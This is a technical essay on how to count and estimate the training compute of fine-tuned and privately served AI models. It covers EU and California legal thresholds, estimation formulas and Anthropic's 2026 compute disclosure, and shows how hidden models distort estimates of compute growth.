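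Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the two training stages where the compute would have gone. Cursor first continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks modeled on real Cursor sessions, updating all the parameters. On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, above the 58.2 of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it but 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the gain there may be small. These scores can't confirm the three-quarters figure, since R1-Zero gained more on its contest from a far smaller addition of compute. The main text of the report doesn't give an operation count for either stage.

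If Robinson is right, the training added to Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2 used three times the base model's compute, *B*, as in the worked example. The cumulative figure for Composer 2 is then 4*B* and the incremental figure is 3*B*. Under the distinct-run rule, Composer 2 isn't counted.

For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts the share of its own additional training at 85%. The base is then 15% of the total, which makes the total about 6.7*B* and the addition about 5.7*B*. Adding this to the 3*B* for Composer 2 gives 8.7*B* for Cursor's own compute, which is correct if Cursor started again from Moonshot's model. If it continued from Composer 2, the 5.7*B* already includes the 3*B*, and the sum counts that work twice. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) as the foundation of both versions, which makes a fresh start more likely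 but not certain. The incremental rule therefore reliably avoids double counting only when the analyst knows which model each version started from.

Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Under the distinct-run rule, which does not count the two Composer versions before it, this model will be the company's first entry and will look like a sudden leap. The cumulative figures would show a more gradual climb, from 4*B* to 6.7*B* to about 67*B*, if the tenfold comparison is with Composer 2.5.

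Composer is weak evidence of how much of their compute the largest laboratories spend on post-training. Cursor built it on someone else's base model, and a company that doesn't pay for pretraining will spend most of its compute on post-training. But many private models have the same origin, so an analyst who drops all fine-tuned models can no longer assume that the loss is small.

### What European and Californian law counts

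Regulators have had to settle the same question, because a company's duties can depend on whether its fine-tuned model counts as new. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), if the company that trained the base model trains it further, the result is still the same model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pretraining run, before or after release, as part of one life cycle.

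A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the compute it adds exceeds one-third of the original model's training compute. This is the incremental rule with a cut-off. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it, so a fixed threshold would treat the two unequally.

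A company often can't know how much compute went into somebody else's model. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. That is about 3.3e22 FLOP, or about 3.3e24 FLOP if the original is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a status the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP.

In the worked example, the ten companies that added 1% do not become providers, but the eleventh does because it added 300%. Composer 2, at three times its base, would reach nine times the threshold. The European Commission published the guidelines eight months before Composer 2 came out. At the time, it expected few modifications to qualify and called the test primarily forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

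The one-third cut-off is based on the expectation that this much compute will change a model significantly. But R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on the contest with training that used one-fifth of its base model's compute. If another company had done the same training on DeepSeek's base model, that training would have fallen below the cut-off. The test is therefore a better measure of how much compute someone used than of how much the model changed.

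For the 1e25 FLOP threshold, the Commission counts compute cumulatively, so a developer that starts from existing weights (a model's trained parameters) has to include the compute that produced them. Suppose a company uses 4e24 FLOP to fine-tune another developer's model, which was trained with 8e24. The total is 1.2e25, and the company counts as a provider because it added half of the original's compute. Read together, the two parts of the guidelines would put the new model in the systemic-risk category even though neither company used 1e25 FLOP.

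The Commission's cumulative total is also wider than Epoch AI's. It includes the compute used to generate non-public training data, even samples the developer discarded. Like Epoch AI, the Commission excludes a teacher model's compute in distillation. It also excludes failed experiments, safety tests and separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Analysts using different definitions can therefore reach different "training compute" figures for the same model, particularly if the developer used a lot of synthetic data.

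California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, uses the cumulative rule. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the definition the same way and adds that most of the law's requirements apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

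In the worked example, the base model, at 5e25 FLOP, and each of the ten small versions are below California's threshold. The eleventh model, at 2e26 FLOP, is above it, and the company that made it used 1.5e26 of that itself.

If the eleventh company had added only 7e25, its model would total 1.2e26 and count as a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that definition. This most naturally means that the developer must have used that much itself, which neither company did. On that reading, nobody would have a frontier developer's duties for a model above the threshold. A lawyer could reply that the definition refers back to the clause that counts the original run, so the base model's compute also counts toward the company that modified it. An analyst counting the models that SB 53 covers has to choose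 between these readings and should state which one the count uses.

California had earlier considered a test that counted only the compute used for fine-tuning. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3e25 operations, according to a California State Assembly summary of the bill. This threshold was the same regardless of how much compute the base model took to train. For a base model trained with 3e26 FLOP, a company in Europe could add just under 1e26 FLOP without becoming a provider, while SB 1047 would have applied at 3e25.

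### Matching the rule to the purpose

Totals of operations, electricity or money should use the incremental rule, which counts only what fine-tuning adds to the base model. A hundred private versions that each add 1% of the base model's total add as much as one more base model, so the effort should go into finding the few large additions.

To compare one model with others, or with a legal threshold, the analyst needs cumulative figures, ideally with pretraining and post-training in separate columns. Cumulative figures should never be added across models. The distinct-run rule suits narrower questions, such as how large pretraining runs will be in 2028 or how many separate runs of a given size to expect.

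Fine-tuned models are hardest to handle when estimating the growth rate of the largest models, which is what most readers of a compute trend want. Dropping every fine-tuned model was harmless while developers added little compute to the base model, but keeping every one fills the sample with near-copies. A workable compromise is to drop a fine-tuned model if its developer added less than a third of the base model's compute, and otherwise to plot it alongside the base model at its total compute, including the base model's.

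The Commission's one-third cut-off works well here because leaving out smaller additions makes no visible difference to the trend line. Adding a third to a model's compute raises its base-10 logarithm by 0.12, while even Epoch AI's best estimates have a factor-of-three error, or 0.48. Composer 2's fourfold increase is a change of 0.60, which is large enough to include. In the worked example, the analyst would plot the base at 5e25 and the eleventh model at 2e26, and leave out the other ten.

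## Estimating compute when the developer publishes no figure

Cumulative and incremental counts both start from a compute figure, which the developers of private models seldom publish. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its own methods, describes how the institute gets one. If the developer reports a figure, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise, it prefers to count the operations from the model's design and training data. It estimates compute from the hardware when it lacks those details, and from benchmark scores when it knows almost nothing else.

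Even a reported figure needs checking. Some developers count a multiplication and the following addition as one operation, whereas Epoch AI counts them as two, so an analyst who copies such a figure unchanged records half of what Epoch AI would. The developer's total may also leave out post-training or, like the European Commission's definition, include the compute used to generate training data.

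### Counting operations

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers it learns in training. When a simple network processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter costs about twice as much again. Training on one token therefore takes about six operations per parameter, and for a whole run:

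training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the data more than once, each pass counts.

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it with a single pass over 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 7e10 × 2e12, or 8.4e23 FLOP.

The factor of six is an approximation, and it gives too high an estimate in Epoch AI's second example, the original transformer that Google researchers described in 2017. That model had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens (300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each). Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives 9.6e18 FLOP, but adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0e18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into lists of numbers. The model looks these values up, which takes no arithmetic. Leaving them out lowers the first estimate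 to 6.8e18 FLOP.

Newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, can cause a much bigger error. Only some of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters process any given token, and the formula should include only those. If one in eight parameters is active, an analyst who uses the advertised total gets a compute estimate eight times too high.

Reinforcement learning adds compute that a count of pretraining tokens leaves out. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on those attempts takes another six. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a developer generated or discarded.

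### Working from the hardware

The other main formula multiplies four things:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. Utilization in large runs is typically 30–50% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

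Meta reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours to train Llama 2 70B on Nvidia's A100 chip, which peaks at 311.84 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format Meta used. Epoch AI put utilization at 40%. Multiplying the chip time by the peak speed and utilization gives 7.7e23 FLOP, 8% below the figure from counting operations.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the hardware estimate comes from the utilization rate. The same chip-hours give 5.8e23 FLOP at 30% utilization and 9.7e23 at 50%, and the estimate would match the operation count exactly at 43.5%. Developers seldom publish their utilization. Epoch AI's database has a value based on useful training operations for only 63 models, so most hardware estimates must use a value from similar runs. Epoch AI therefore uses the operation count when it can.

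Estimates based on chip-hours also require care. Meta's report gives 3.3 million hours for pretraining the whole Llama 2 family, and an analyst who assigned all of them to the 70B model would nearly double the estimate of its compute. For older models, analysts may also have to guess the number format. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, and Epoch AI had to assume 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization to arrive at 8.1e21 FLOP.

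### Scores, prices and budgets

When the developer reveals neither the design nor the hardware, analysts estimate compute from something that rises with it. Epoch AI uses benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It combines the results from many benchmarks and checks the fit against scores it held back.

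Suppose that on some benchmark a model with 1e24 FLOP scores 40% and one with 1e25 scores 70%. The standard S-shaped curve through those two points, the logistic function, turns higher scores into these estimates:

| Score of the unknown model | Implied training compute |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.7e25 |
| 90% | 1.2e26 |
| 95% | 4.7e26 |

Near the top of the benchmark, a score five points higher quadruples the compute estimate. A slightly better prompt, or a few test questions that leaked into the training data, could account for that difference.

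A bigger problem is that the relation between score and compute keeps shifting. Epoch AI notes that as training methods improve, developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a curve fitted to models one year older than the unknown one would overestimate its compute sixfold, and the 1.2e26 in the table should be 2e25. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting only to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it kept those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This becomes difficult when the most efficient developers have stopped publishing compute figures, because no recent models are left to fit.

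Post-training further weakens the relation between compute and ability scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's ability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its reasoning model o3 (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, in IT之家's account), yet it scores 137 against o3's 149. An analyst using only the scores would guess that o3 used more compute than GPT-4.5, but the loss figures suggest that the reverse could easily be true, at least for pretraining.

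The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are an uncertain guide to training compute, because loss falls with better methods or data as well as with more compute, and the two companies measure it on different text. Loss may still be a better clue than other measures, since Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital adds that, by one outside assessment, OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Researchers disagree about why, so the faster decline doesn't establish that compute suddenly jumped.

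Prices give a rougher estimate. Suppose a developer charges $5 per million input tokens and keeps 70% as margin, so processing them costs $1.50. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour, $1.50 buys 45 minutes. At 1e15 operations per second and 40% utilization, the chip performs about 1.1e18 operations in that time, or 1.1e12 per token. Reading a token takes two operations per active parameter, so the model has roughly 540 billion active parameters. If the developer trained it on 60 tokens per parameter, the operation-counting formula gives about 1e26 FLOP of training compute.

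Every number in that chain except the price is a guess. An error in the model's size is squared in the compute estimate, because a bigger model also gets proportionally more training tokens. Assuming a margin of 50% instead of 70% changes the estimate to 2.9e26. The price is also less informative for a privately served model, since a company that sells to a few chosen customers has little reason to set its price close to cost.

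Reported budgets convert more directly to compute. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, which at 35% utilization comes to 6.3e25 FLOP. But the estimate depends on what the $100 million paid for. If half went to experiments before the final run, the estimate halves. If the sum was the purchase price of a cluster that the run used for three months, the true figure is smaller by a factor of ten or more.

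### How Epoch AI records its confidence

Epoch AI gives each estimate a label that stands for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | Error allowed in either direction | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10 times | An ambiguity in the hardware details, as with the medical model MedBERT |
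| Speculative | 31 times | Run length and hardware are themselves estimates, as with GPT-4 |

MedBERT's developers said they trained it for a week on one V100, but didn't say which number format they used or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits. Those two details alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

People often quote 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, but that estimate rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and its uncertainty label allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.5e23 to 6.2e26 FLOP. Compute could then have grown by anything from 1.3 to 15 times a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, compared with 3.0 to 6.7 times if the error were at most a factor of three. Both extremes are unlikely, but they are possible under this label.

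Each confidence label describes the least certain of three values: compute, number of parameters and size of the training data. A model whose developer reported its compute precisely can still get a poor label because somebody had to guess the size of its training data. An analyst who keeps only "Confident" entries will therefore drop some good compute figures. Most of the labels don't describe compute at all, since 3,535 models have a label and only 1,429 have a compute figure.

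### What outsiders know about a private model

Training compute for Llama 2 70B is easy to estimate because Meta published nearly everything the formulas need. For a model available only to selected customers, outsiders usually have only the less useful half of those inputs.

| Input | Llama 2 70B | Typical privately served model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 70 billion | Secret |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | Secret |
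| Chip type and chip-hours | A100, 1,720,320 hours | Secret, apart from press reports about clusters |
| Utilization | Estimated at 40% | Estimated, if there is a run to apply it to |
| Benchmark scores | Anyone can run the tests | The developer's own results, and whatever customers report |
| Price | Free to download | Sometimes public |
| Developer's total computing power | Not needed | Outside estimates |

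Analysts shouldn't expect outside audits to supply missing compute figures, even when the auditor has private access. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The size and method of a training run are obvious candidates for removal on those grounds.

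### Setting a ceiling

Even when nobody can estimate a run, the hardware limits how large it can have been. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 1e15 operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 35% utilization:

100,000 × 1e15 × 8.64e6 × 0.35 = 3.0e26 FLOP

A run at that utilization could not exceed 3e26 on that cluster in that time. A very well-tuned run at 50% utilization could reach 4.3e26, and the chips could do at most 8.6e26 at 100%. An analyst who wants a true ceiling should use 8.6e26 and give 3e26 as the practical one.

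The ceilings above assume 16-bit arithmetic. They double for an 8-bit run, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and Epoch AI counts operations in both formats equally.

An upper bound on training compute is most useful when the developer had a small cluster or little time. If a company released a private version 30 days after the base model came out, and had no earlier access to it, the cluster above could have added at most 9e25 FLOP at 35% utilization, regardless of the company's claims about the scale of its training. Such a bound is often the most useful estimate available for a fine-tuned private model.

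The available upper bound on Claude Mythos Preview's training compute is loose. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two months before Anthropic's staff began using the model. If all three had devoted all their chips to one 100-day run at 35% utilization, they could have performed about 1.2e28 operations. This is below the 3e28 at the top of the "Speculative" range around Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 1e27. A more realistic assumption is that Anthropic had a third of those chips and used a fifth of its share for the run, which gives 8e26. But both fractions are invented, and Greenblatt also reasoned from Anthropic's total computing power, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't confirm either one.

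A ceiling is also a poor estimate of the compute a developer actually used to train a model. Developers also use their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train other models, and they may stop a run early because further training is no longer worthwhile. Events in December 2026 showed that the ceiling can be far above the actual figure.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining loss curve in response to a similar release by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He published it with a statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 1e26 FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. His co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said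 that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and that the disclosure would have some downside for Anthropic.

The figure includes post-training, as McCandlish clarified on X, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A reader could easily have taken it for pretraining alone, since it appeared in an article about pretraining loss. Including post-training makes the statement much stronger, because if the figure left out reinforcement learning, a model could have stayed under 1e26 by that count while using several times as much in total.

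It is less clear which models the statement covers. In the wording quoted in backslashN's thread, McCandlish said "most" and added that these models include some that advanced the frontier. That majority could consist largely of the small, cheap models that every developer sells alongside its best one, although his addition means that at least some strong models are also under the threshold. The wording names no exceptions and refers only to released models. Mythos Preview may or may not count as released, but the internal-only models on Anthropic's charts do not.

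Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, replied in the same thread that the wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He thought some of Anthropic's other Opus models likely used less than 1e26, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. This is an outsider's reading, but it is sensible because one would expect the exceptions to be the largest and most expensive models.

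Nesov had published an estimate of his own before the disclosure, so his reply shows what went wrong with one. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x with 3e26 FLOP, in 8-bit arithmetic, on about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. He now guesses about half as many chips. He arrived at the model's size partly by working back from the company's profit margin on serving it, as in the pricing example above, and his revision changes several links in that chain at once:

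| | Before the disclosure | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Compute from the operation-counting formula | 3.0e26 | 7.3e25 |

The last row follows from the other two numerical rows. Under the old assumptions, the model was trained on 78 trillion tokens, and 6 × 6.5e11 × 7.8e13 is 3.0e26. Under the new ones, it was trained on 27 trillion. Halving the tokens per parameter and reducing the size by less than a third were enough to cut the total to about a quarter. Nesov's new figures are no better documented than his old ones. He chose them to fit under Anthropic's limit, and other combinations would fit equally well.

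The estimate was speculative, and an error of a factor of four is within Epoch AI's "Likely" range. The direction of the error should worry analysts more than its size. Anthropic claims that public estimates have typically been too high, and errors that are mostly in the same direction don't cancel out when analysts average many models. One probable cause is that compute requirements have fallen, while estimates calibrated on older models assume older methods. Assuming that a run used the whole of a known cluster would also make estimates too high.

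Cutting every developer's estimate by the same factor would be a mistake. McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other companies' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If he is right, an estimate of 3e26 FLOP could be correct for a model from OpenAI or Google but far too high for an equally capable Claude model. He also said that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the compute threshold for large developers from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP, a change he expects would affect Anthropic more than most.

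Distillation also complicates these estimates. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have come partly from continued training on Mythos 5's output. If so, the figure for Opus 4.8 could be low because it leaves out the compute used for Mythos 5, just as the figures for the smaller Llama 4 models leave out the compute used for Behemoth, their teacher.

The disclosure also led Nesov to revise his estimates for future models. He had expected the largest 2027 models to start with about 6e27 FLOP of 8-bit pretraining. He now suggests about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit for a large run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. backslashN worried that if frontier models need so little compute, international agreements that monitor large clusters would miss dangerous projects. Nesov answered that this depends on the capability. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor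 of three, a developer would still need 1e26 FLOP to match it.

### Leaving a blank or entering a guess

For a model such as Mythos Preview, an analyst can record compute as missing or enter a speculative figure, which introduces measurement error.

In 2026, the developers that publish parameter counts and chip-hours are mostly those that release their models for download, while the strongest commercial models come from companies that publish neither. Because the data are not missing at random, an analyst who plots only documented models ends up with a trend for open developers and may label it a trend for the industry.

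Guessing a model's compute keeps the model in the sample but adds any error in the guess to the analysis. Suppose an analyst guesses the compute of ten models, and each guess is randomly too high or too low by a factor of four. The errors mostly cancel in the average, leaving a typical error of a factor of about 1.5. If all ten guesses are four times too high, the average is also four times too high, and adding a hundred more guesses made the same way doesn't reduce the error. When such guesses are concentrated among the newest models, they also change the slope of the fitted trend line.

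Some compute estimates are inferred from benchmark scores, so using them to study how scores depend on compute would be circular. Epoch AI warns against this use and records the estimation method for each model so that users can exclude those estimates.

Analysts could make more use of a third option in Epoch AI's database, a field that marks models whose training took, or may have taken, at least 1e23 FLOP. The field marks 521 models, including some without a compute figure, so an entry can record what is known about a model's training compute without a specific estimate. The same approach works with ranges. An entry for Mythos Preview could leave the compute field empty and list a ceiling of 1.2e28 FLOP, with a note on how the ceiling was calculated and a separate column for Greenblatt's guess.

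Anthropic's statement gives an upper limit of 1e26 for most Claude models released in 2026. Entering that figure for every model would treat the limit as an estimate and overstate the compute of most of them. The limit can't be assigned to any particular model either, because "most" allows exceptions and Anthropic hasn't said which models they are. An analyst can only use the statement to check a whole set of estimates. If more than half of the entries for these models are above 1e26, the set is wrong.

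A point estimate seems justified when the developer or good reporting supplies at least one physical input, such as parameter count, chip-hours or cluster size. If the only evidence is the model's score, price or place on the trend, a blank entry with a range beside it is better. GPT-4 qualifies for a point estimate only narrowly, because the reporting on its hardware was secondhand, and Mythos Preview does not qualify.

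## Working out how missing models change the growth rate

The growth rate is the slope of a line fitted to the data, whether analysts leave private models blank or enter guesses for them. Some errors change that slope far more than others. A dozen missing models can leave the growth rate unchanged, while one wrong figure at the end of a short series can cut it from 4.5 times a year to 3.6.

### Why only a changing gap matters

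Suppose the compute of the largest models really does grow by a constant factor each year. A data set may record less than the true figure on a given date because it shows a smaller model in place of a hidden one, shows a model late, or relies on an estimate that is too low. The gap is the ratio of true to recorded compute. If the largest run took 3e25 FLOP and the data set shows 1e25, the gap is a factor of three, or 0.48 in base-10 logarithms. An overestimate gives a gap below one, and its logarithm is negative. At every date:

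log(recorded) = log(true) − log(gap)

Analysts usually fit the line by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The resulting slope is a weighted sum of the logarithms, with weights that depend only on the dates, so it splits in the same way:

fitted slope = true slope − slope of a line fitted to log(gap)

If the gap is the same on every date, the line fitted to it is flat. The chart is then too low by a constant factor, but the growth rate is right. Growth looks too slow if the gap widens and too fast if it narrows.

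Errors in the first and last years change the slope most, because those years have the largest weights. For five points a year apart, the weights are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They add up to zero, so a constant error cancels out. An error in the third year has no effect on the slope, while an error in the last year changes it by a fifth of the error's logarithm. The last point's weight falls as the series gets longer, from 0.5 with three yearly points to about 0.05 with ten.

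### Four cases at 4.5 times a year

If true growth is 4.5 times a year, the base-10 logarithm of compute rises by 0.653 a year.

If every model enters the data six months after its training ends, the chart shows the frontier as it was half a year earlier. At 4.5x growth per year, the frontier grows by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1, in six months. The recorded level is therefore too low by a factor of 2.1 on every date, but the fitted growth rate is still 4.5x per year.

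If the lag between the end of training and release grows from three to nine months over a five-year period, the recorded dates span five and a half years, but compute rises only as much as it did in five. The slope falls from 0.653 to 0.653 × 5 / 5.5 = 0.594, or growth of about 3.9 times a year. If companies instead cut the lag from nine months to three, the same calculation gives 5.3 times a year.

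**A smaller model in the last position.** The sample has one model a year for five years, and the last is a third the size of the one the developer did not release. The base-10 logarithm of three is 0.477. In a least-squares fit to five yearly points, the slope changes by a fifth of any change in the last point, which here is 0.095. The slope falls from 0.653 to 0.558, so the estimated growth rate falls from about 4.5 to 3.6 times a year. With ten yearly points, the same replacement lowers it to 4.2.

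If an analyst records the last of the five models at twice its true compute, the base-10 logarithm of its compute is 0.301 too high. This raises the slope by 0.060 to 0.713, or growth of about 5.2 times a year.

Leaving a model out affects the growth rate differently from recording a smaller one in its place. Deleting the hidden model changes the fitted rate only if that model is off the trend, because otherwise the other four points already define the same line. If the last model took three times the compute that the trend predicts, a fit that includes it gives growth of 5.6 times a year, and a fit without it gives 4.5. A blank entry for a private model therefore distorts the growth rate less than it might seem to, provided that no smaller model takes its place.

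### Which date the data sets record

Every published trend includes release lag because Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release. If it knows only the month, it uses the 15th, and if only the year, July 1. These conventions can put a model's date off by up to six months in either direction, but the errors are roughly random and should have little effect on the slope.

Release lag alone is unlikely to distort a long trend badly unless delays grow to a year or more. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Master was beating professional players online by January 2017, but Epoch AI dates it October 19, 2017, about nine months later. In 2026, 105 days passed between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the first public model of its class. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, 105 days of growth is a factor of 1.5. If the lag had grown from zero to 105 days over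 five years, the recorded growth rate would be about 4.1 times a year instead of 4.5.

Longer training runs have a similar effect when growth is measured by the date developers committed the compute. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4 times a year across 38 language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest when published. If runs lasted two months at the start of a four-year period, at that rate they would last 7.7 months at its end, so the start dates would span 5.7 months less than the publication dates. Growth of 4.5 times a year by publication date would then be about 5.5 times a year by start date. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who compares training compute with chip purchases should probably use the start date.

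That trend will also end. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029.

### What happens when a large model is hidden

Most estimates of frontier growth use a running top N, meaning the N largest models recorded so far. Omitting a large model therefore removes its data point and also lowers the threshold that later models must meet to be included.

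Epoch AI published a list of notable models with its all-model trend, which ends in September 2025. The tenth-largest model on the list by training compute is xAI's Grok-2, at 3.0e25 FLOP, and the eleventh is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2.7e25. If xAI had kept Grok 4 secret, the threshold for the top ten would have dropped to 2.7e25. A new model at 2.8e25 would then have entered the sample only because Grok 4, which used eighteen times as much compute, was missing.

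How much a missing model changes the growth rate depends on N. When N is one, the sample contains only record holders, and hiding one of them can noticeably change the fitted line. The largest models on that list by calendar year are GPT-3 for 2020, FLAN 137B for 2021, Minerva for 2022, Gemini 1.0 Ultra for 2023, GPT-4o for 2024 and Grok 4 for 2025. A line fitted to these six figures, spaced one year apart, rises by a factor of 4.0 per year. The table shows the result if developers had hidden the largest models of 2025, one after another.

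| Hidden models | Largest remaining 2025 model | Its compute (FLOP) | Fitted growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Grok 4 | 5.0e26 | 4.0 times |
| Grok 4 | Grok 3 | 3.5e26 | 3.8 times |
| Grok 4, Grok 3 | GPT-4.5 | 2.1e26 | 3.6 times |
| Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | 2.9 times |

Leaving out Grok 4 alone barely changes the growth rate because two other models of similar size were public. The large drop comes only when all three are left out, and two of them belong to the same company. One secretive developer therefore distorts a frontier trend fairly little, but the distortion can be large if every leading developer is secretive at the same time.

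An error in one model changes the estimated growth rate less when the sample is larger. Suppose a sample has 63 models, about as many as Epoch AI's top-ten sample since 2018, spread evenly over seven years, with growth of 4.2 times a year. Recording the newest model at a third of its true value lowers the estimate only to 4.1. Recording the ten newest models at a third of their true values lowers it to 3.7.

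Small private fine-tunes hardly affect a top-N trend. A company that adds 5e23 FLOP to an open model trained with 5e24 ends up with less than a fifth of the compute needed to enter the top ten. A private version of a leading model can reach the top ten if the analyst uses cumulative compute, but its data point nearly coincides with its base model's, so leaving it out barely changes the trend. Only fine-tunes that add a lot of compute, on the scale Cursor reports for Composer 2, can become hidden frontier models in their own right.

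### How the choice of sample moved the 2024 estimate

Epoch AI's 2024 study of compute growth is the most detailed published test of these choices. It used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 in Epoch's 2022 study. The researchers fitted straight lines to the logarithms of compute and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the data. They then repeated the analysis on narrower samples.

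| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
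| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The language-model rows show how starting from a low base raises a sample's growth rate. Language models were small in 2017, and their training compute grew quickly until about 2020, when the largest caught up with the biggest AI systems of any kind. After that, they grew at about the same pace as the rest of the frontier. An analyst who projected continued growth of 9.5 times a year would have mistaken this catch-up for a permanent trend.

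The growth rate also depends on how "frontier" is defined. An older Epoch AI definition picked models that stood well above the average for their time, measured over a two-year window. Applied to the 2024 data, it gives growth of 3.7 times a year, against 5.3 for the top-ten rule. Epoch AI prefers the top-ten rule because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute.

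The two AlphaGo systems affect the estimated growth rate more than any other models in the study. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero by having them play enormous numbers of simulated games, which took most of their compute. Earlier versions of the database ranked AlphaGo Zero as the largest training run until August 2021. Two very high points just before 2018 flatten the line that follows, so including them lowers recent growth from 4.2 to 3.3. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because it considered them untypical of modern machine learning.

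Leaving out the two AlphaGo systems is reasonable, but another option is to keep every model and fit a different line. The growth rate of 3.3 times a year comes from a line that can bend in 2018 but not jump. If the line can also jump, the study's fit gives 4.35 times a year with the AlphaGo systems included. The shape of the line affects the growth rate about as much as dropping the two models does.

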